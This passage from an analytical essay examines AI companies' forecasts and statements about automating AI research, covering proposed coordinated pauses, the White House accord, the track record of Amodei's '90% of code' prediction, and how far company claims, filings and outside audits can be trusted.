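Altman seems to want the labs to coordinate. In September, he told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to a Bloomberg report that Siddiqui describes. In a later policy statement, OpenAI promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards, with or without government support. It also promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

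Pachocki wants such standards to become mandatory. He proposes that auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforce safety requirements that a lab must meet before it continues scaling, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common in the meantime. In October, 400 scientists including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

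Some people distrust these proposals. According to Fudenberg and Koh, critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A rule that slowed every company at the frontier would also slow any newcomer about to overtake the leaders. Anthropic says a pacing mechanism should be "lawful", perhaps because competition authorities tend to be suspicious when rivals agree to hold back their products.

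The US government has shown little interest in a slowdown. In late September, President Donald Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But Condon reports that Trump later told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.

On 29 September, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for all AI. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

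None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop its models or how much of its research it may automate, so they don't change the payoffs in the table. All six companies are American, but Anthropic's conditions for a pause require labs in several countries. The auditors may be the most useful part if they can see unreleased models and report how capable those models are, because a lab that agreed to slow down would then find it harder to build a secret lead. If they only check whether a company follows its own procedures, its rivals will still have to wait for a release to learn how far ahead it is.

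## How far can the companies' statements be trusted?

OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 could mean that the company is trying to build one by then, that it expects to succeed, or that it wants investors, recruits and governments to think so. Companies often set targets they only half expect to meet, and when Altman announced this one, he wrote that OpenAI might "totally fail". A stated goal is therefore fairly good evidence of what a company is working on, but much weaker evidence of when it will finish. Knowing what the company gains if people believe the statement, and how its earlier forecasts turned out, also helps in judging it.

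### Reasons to exaggerate

Investors who expect a lab's research to keep speeding itself up have a reason to pay far more for its shares than its current revenue would justify. Anthropic published its June essay on recursive self-improvement (RSI) about a week after filing confidential paperwork to sell shares. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion, and that some observers wondered whether the essay was partly meant to stir up hype. Two weeks before the shares were due to start trading, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) mentions the estimate alongside the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was aiming for.

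Ambitious goals also attract staff. Field's interviewees thought that people who believe in the technology are more likely to work at AI companies, which offer very large salaries and research budgets. If a lab is full of such people, they could sincerely overestimate its progress.

Even warnings can help a company sell its products. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, December 2025) reported that Anthropic's emphasis on safety was helping it win large business customers. Warnings may also shape regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wanted rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects this. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), a Chinese article on the sudden popularity of RSI, similarly argues that only the leading companies can easily afford safety reviews. But it adds that Nvidia, whose chief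 executive dismisses the warnings, also has a commercial interest because it sells chips.

### Reasons to understate

A lab that announced it was close to replacing its researchers might invite new rules. Anthropic learned in June how quickly the US government could restrict its models. The company would also have to take the extra precautions its own safety policy requires once AI doubles the pace of progress.

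This may have affected Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic put the speed-up below two in the public version but called a figure above two plausible in the private one. In Anthropic's partial defence, Brinsa reports that it also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public version left out useful information, but it didn't hide the uncertainty completely. SiliconANGLE noted that the company publicly admitted to being less confident than before that it was below the threshold.

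A company might also not want to alarm share buyers. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's and OpenAI's lawyers would turn "we might cause the end of civilization" into a risk factor for investors. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, apparently to make the company sound as normal as possible.

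A faster research programme appeals to investors but worries regulators, and Anthropic was addressing both in the autumn of 2026. No single correction therefore applies to everything a lab publishes.

### Ninety per cent of whose code?

The best-known forecast about automating programming comes from a public interview on 10 March 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of the code, saying "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". The first forecast had a deadline of 10 September 2025. The second is hard to score because Amodei said only "may". He also expected programmers to still specify what the software should do and make the main design decisions.

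Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, but he was answering a question about jobs in general, which suggests he meant everyone's. If so, he was badly wrong. Just after the deadline, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude put AI's share of the code that reached production at 20% to 25%. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but a study published in *Science* the following January found a similar share, about 29%, for Python functions written in the United States and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

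Amodei defended the forecast by applying it to fewer companies. He told Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed even this, based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees. In October 2025, it estimated that AI wrote more like 50% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. The share would probably be closer to 90% if single-use scripts were also counted.

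| Whose code | Date of estimate | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production code across the industry | About September 2025 | 20% to 25% |
| Merged code at Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | October 2025 | Probably closer to 90% than 50% |
| US Python functions on GitHub | Published January 2026 | About 29% |
| Anthropic's code, according to a spokesperson | January 2026 | 70% to 90% |
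| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% |

Anthropic calls its May figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and some of the lines not credited to Claude came from other software. Even so, it was reporting "more than 80%" eight months after the date by which Amodei had predicted 90%. His prediction was probably about six months to a year too early for his own company, and further off for everyone else.

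*Claim Chowder* (2026), from the technology blog Daring Fireball, suggested that by March 2026 AI might well be writing more than 90% of all new code. This was an impression rather than a measurement, and some of that code was for software that nobody would have written without AI. If programmers still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines for new projects, AI writes 90% of the code without taking over any of the programmers' existing work. A correct forecast of AI's share of code is therefore weak evidence of how much work has been automated.

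### Other forecasts with dates

Anthropic did better in its June essay. It reported that the length of software task a model could complete with 50% success had been doubling about every four months, reaching 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6. If this continued, it said, models could become able to complete tasks that take a person days during 2026. Starting from 12 hours in March, the trend implies about 34 hours by September. Naam's September estimate of 26.7 hours was for 80% success, a stricter standard, so the models were probably ahead of the trend on benchmarks, though far behind it on real research work.

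OpenAI judged its intern a qualified success. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei made another forecast, saying the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). That period ends in January 2027, and this looks like another missed forecast. In October, OpenAI's agents still needed help with most tasks of four to eight hours, and people were still involved in most of Google DeepMind's code changes.

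Anthropic has also forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research interprets this as requiring AI that could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Its *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects the forecast to be clearly disproved by the middle of 2027.

Outsiders' forecasts have sometimes been too cautious. In the same post, Redwood Research expected AI to perhaps double the speed of research engineering at frontier labs by early 2027. Anthropic had probably passed that by the autumn of 2026, since doubling the overall pace takes a much larger speed-up in engineering. *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers thought extreme, was also slightly slow on this measure. Mowshowitz puts METR's estimate several months ahead of it.

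In this small sample, the companies seem to have been better at forecasting test results than how much real work AI would take over. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had progressed roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That accuracy is respectable for a forecast made ten years ahead, but less useful for his January 2026 estimate that AI might be one or two years from building its successor, because a two-year error would move the later date to January 2030.

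### What would a false statement cost?

A company's statement is better evidence if the company would be unlikely to make it if it were false. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a lab expects to automate its research soon. A lab that expects this has a 90% chance of announcing it as a goal, and a lab that doesn't still has a 60% chance, because the announcement pleases investors. Hearing the announcement should raise your estimate only to 60%. Now suppose instead that the lab gives up billions in sales to run research agents, which it would do 50% of the time if it were sincere and 5% if it weren't. That should raise your estimate from 50% to about 91%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why costly actions deserve more weight than interviews.

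Speakers risk the least in interviews, since they can always fall back on a narrower claim, as Amodei did with Benioff. Social media posts carry similarly little risk. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, wrote that AI produced "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, while a company spokesperson said 70% to 90%.

Blog posts and technical reports are somewhat more reliable than off-the-cuff remarks because colleagues who know the true figures read them. Redwood Research distrusts Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks but believes precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, which go through more checks. Anthropic's June essay also included results that weakened its case, such as Claude's poor score when researchers had already chosen well, though the company chose what to measure. Promises are even less reliable because a company can withdraw them. In February 2026,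 Anthropic dropped its commitment never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that if Anthropic alone stopped, it "wouldn't actually help anyone".

A false statement in a securities filing can be expensive for the company, because people who bought the shares can sue. But no regulator vouches for the contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Filings are most reliable on revenue and signed contracts. Their warnings are less reliable as forecasts, because lawyers have a strong incentive to list anything that could go wrong.

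Outside audits are harder to fake, but their value depends on their terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR's reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Evaluators had much more access for the assessment METR published in November, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Salvaggio still questions METR's independence because of its close ties to the industry. METR takes no payment for such work, so the more plausible worries are that its staff share the labs' outlook or fear losing access.

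Money and computing power are the most expensive things for a company to commit just for show. Rijo puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $895.4 billion, a total that is hard to explain unless the company expects AI to become far more valuable. But Anthropic would also need that computing power to serve customers, so the total is only weak evidence about automated research. The share of computing that goes to research is more informative, though it also includes ordinary experiments.

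Applied to the main claims about automated research, this ranking gives mixed results:

| Claim | Best evidence for it | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of Anthropic's code | The company's count of merged lines | Far, as a share of code; much less as a measure of productivity |
| OpenAI has an automated research intern | OpenAI's own usage data | Fairly far for short tasks; the multi-day part is unproven |
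| Anthropic's progress has about doubled | METR's assessment, with redactions | Fairly far that it sped up; less far on the size and cause |
| Anthropic's business depends on closing the loop | Its prospectus and its research spending | Far, as a description of strategy |
| OpenAI will have an automated researcher by March 2028 | A livestream and company plans | Far, as an intention; not very far, as a date |
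| Anthropic would pause if its rivals verifiably did | A blog post | Not very far, since nobody has tested it |

Field recommends that Congress question chief executives and senior researchers about RSI under oath. A false answer would then have much more serious consequences than one given on a podcast, though an honest witness could still be wrong about when RSI will arrive.

### Is it just marketing?

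A sceptic could say that AI companies need enormous sums of money, and that machines that build better machines would justify almost any investment. On this view, warnings help the sales pitch because they imply that the product is very powerful. Nobody can disprove the claim, since Anthropic's essay gives no date for full RSI and the looser meaning of the term covers things labs already do. A company also risks little by calling for a pause that will never happen. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that many people think Anthropic's condition for a pause, that no competitor uses it to get ahead, is nearly impossible to meet soon.

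In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that Anthropic's call to slow down is genuine. He thinks the growing share of AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all joining the recursive self-improvement "hype train".

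The sceptics are right about the incentives, but the idea is much older than the companies. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger said it was "demonstrably false" that talk of human extinction was a corporate stunt, because researchers' concerns go back decades. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but thought they were mostly scared of what they were building.

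People without AI to sell share the concern. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quotes a physics professor who calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Twenty of Field's 25 interviewees ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, so at least 13 of the other 18 agreed, though the sample may have leaned towards people who worry about the subject.

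Some of the companies' behaviour also fits badly with pure marketing. A company that only wanted hype would presumably make its boldest claims in public, but Anthropic allowed for a larger speed-up in its private report than in its public one. It also put less emphasis on the danger in its prospectus, the document aimed most directly at investors, than on its blog.

The companies' sincerity doesn't make their dates reliable. Good was also sincere, and he expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Sixteen of Field's interviewees expressed doubts at some point about whether AI's improvements would lead to further improvements, and this feedback matters most for a company's lead.
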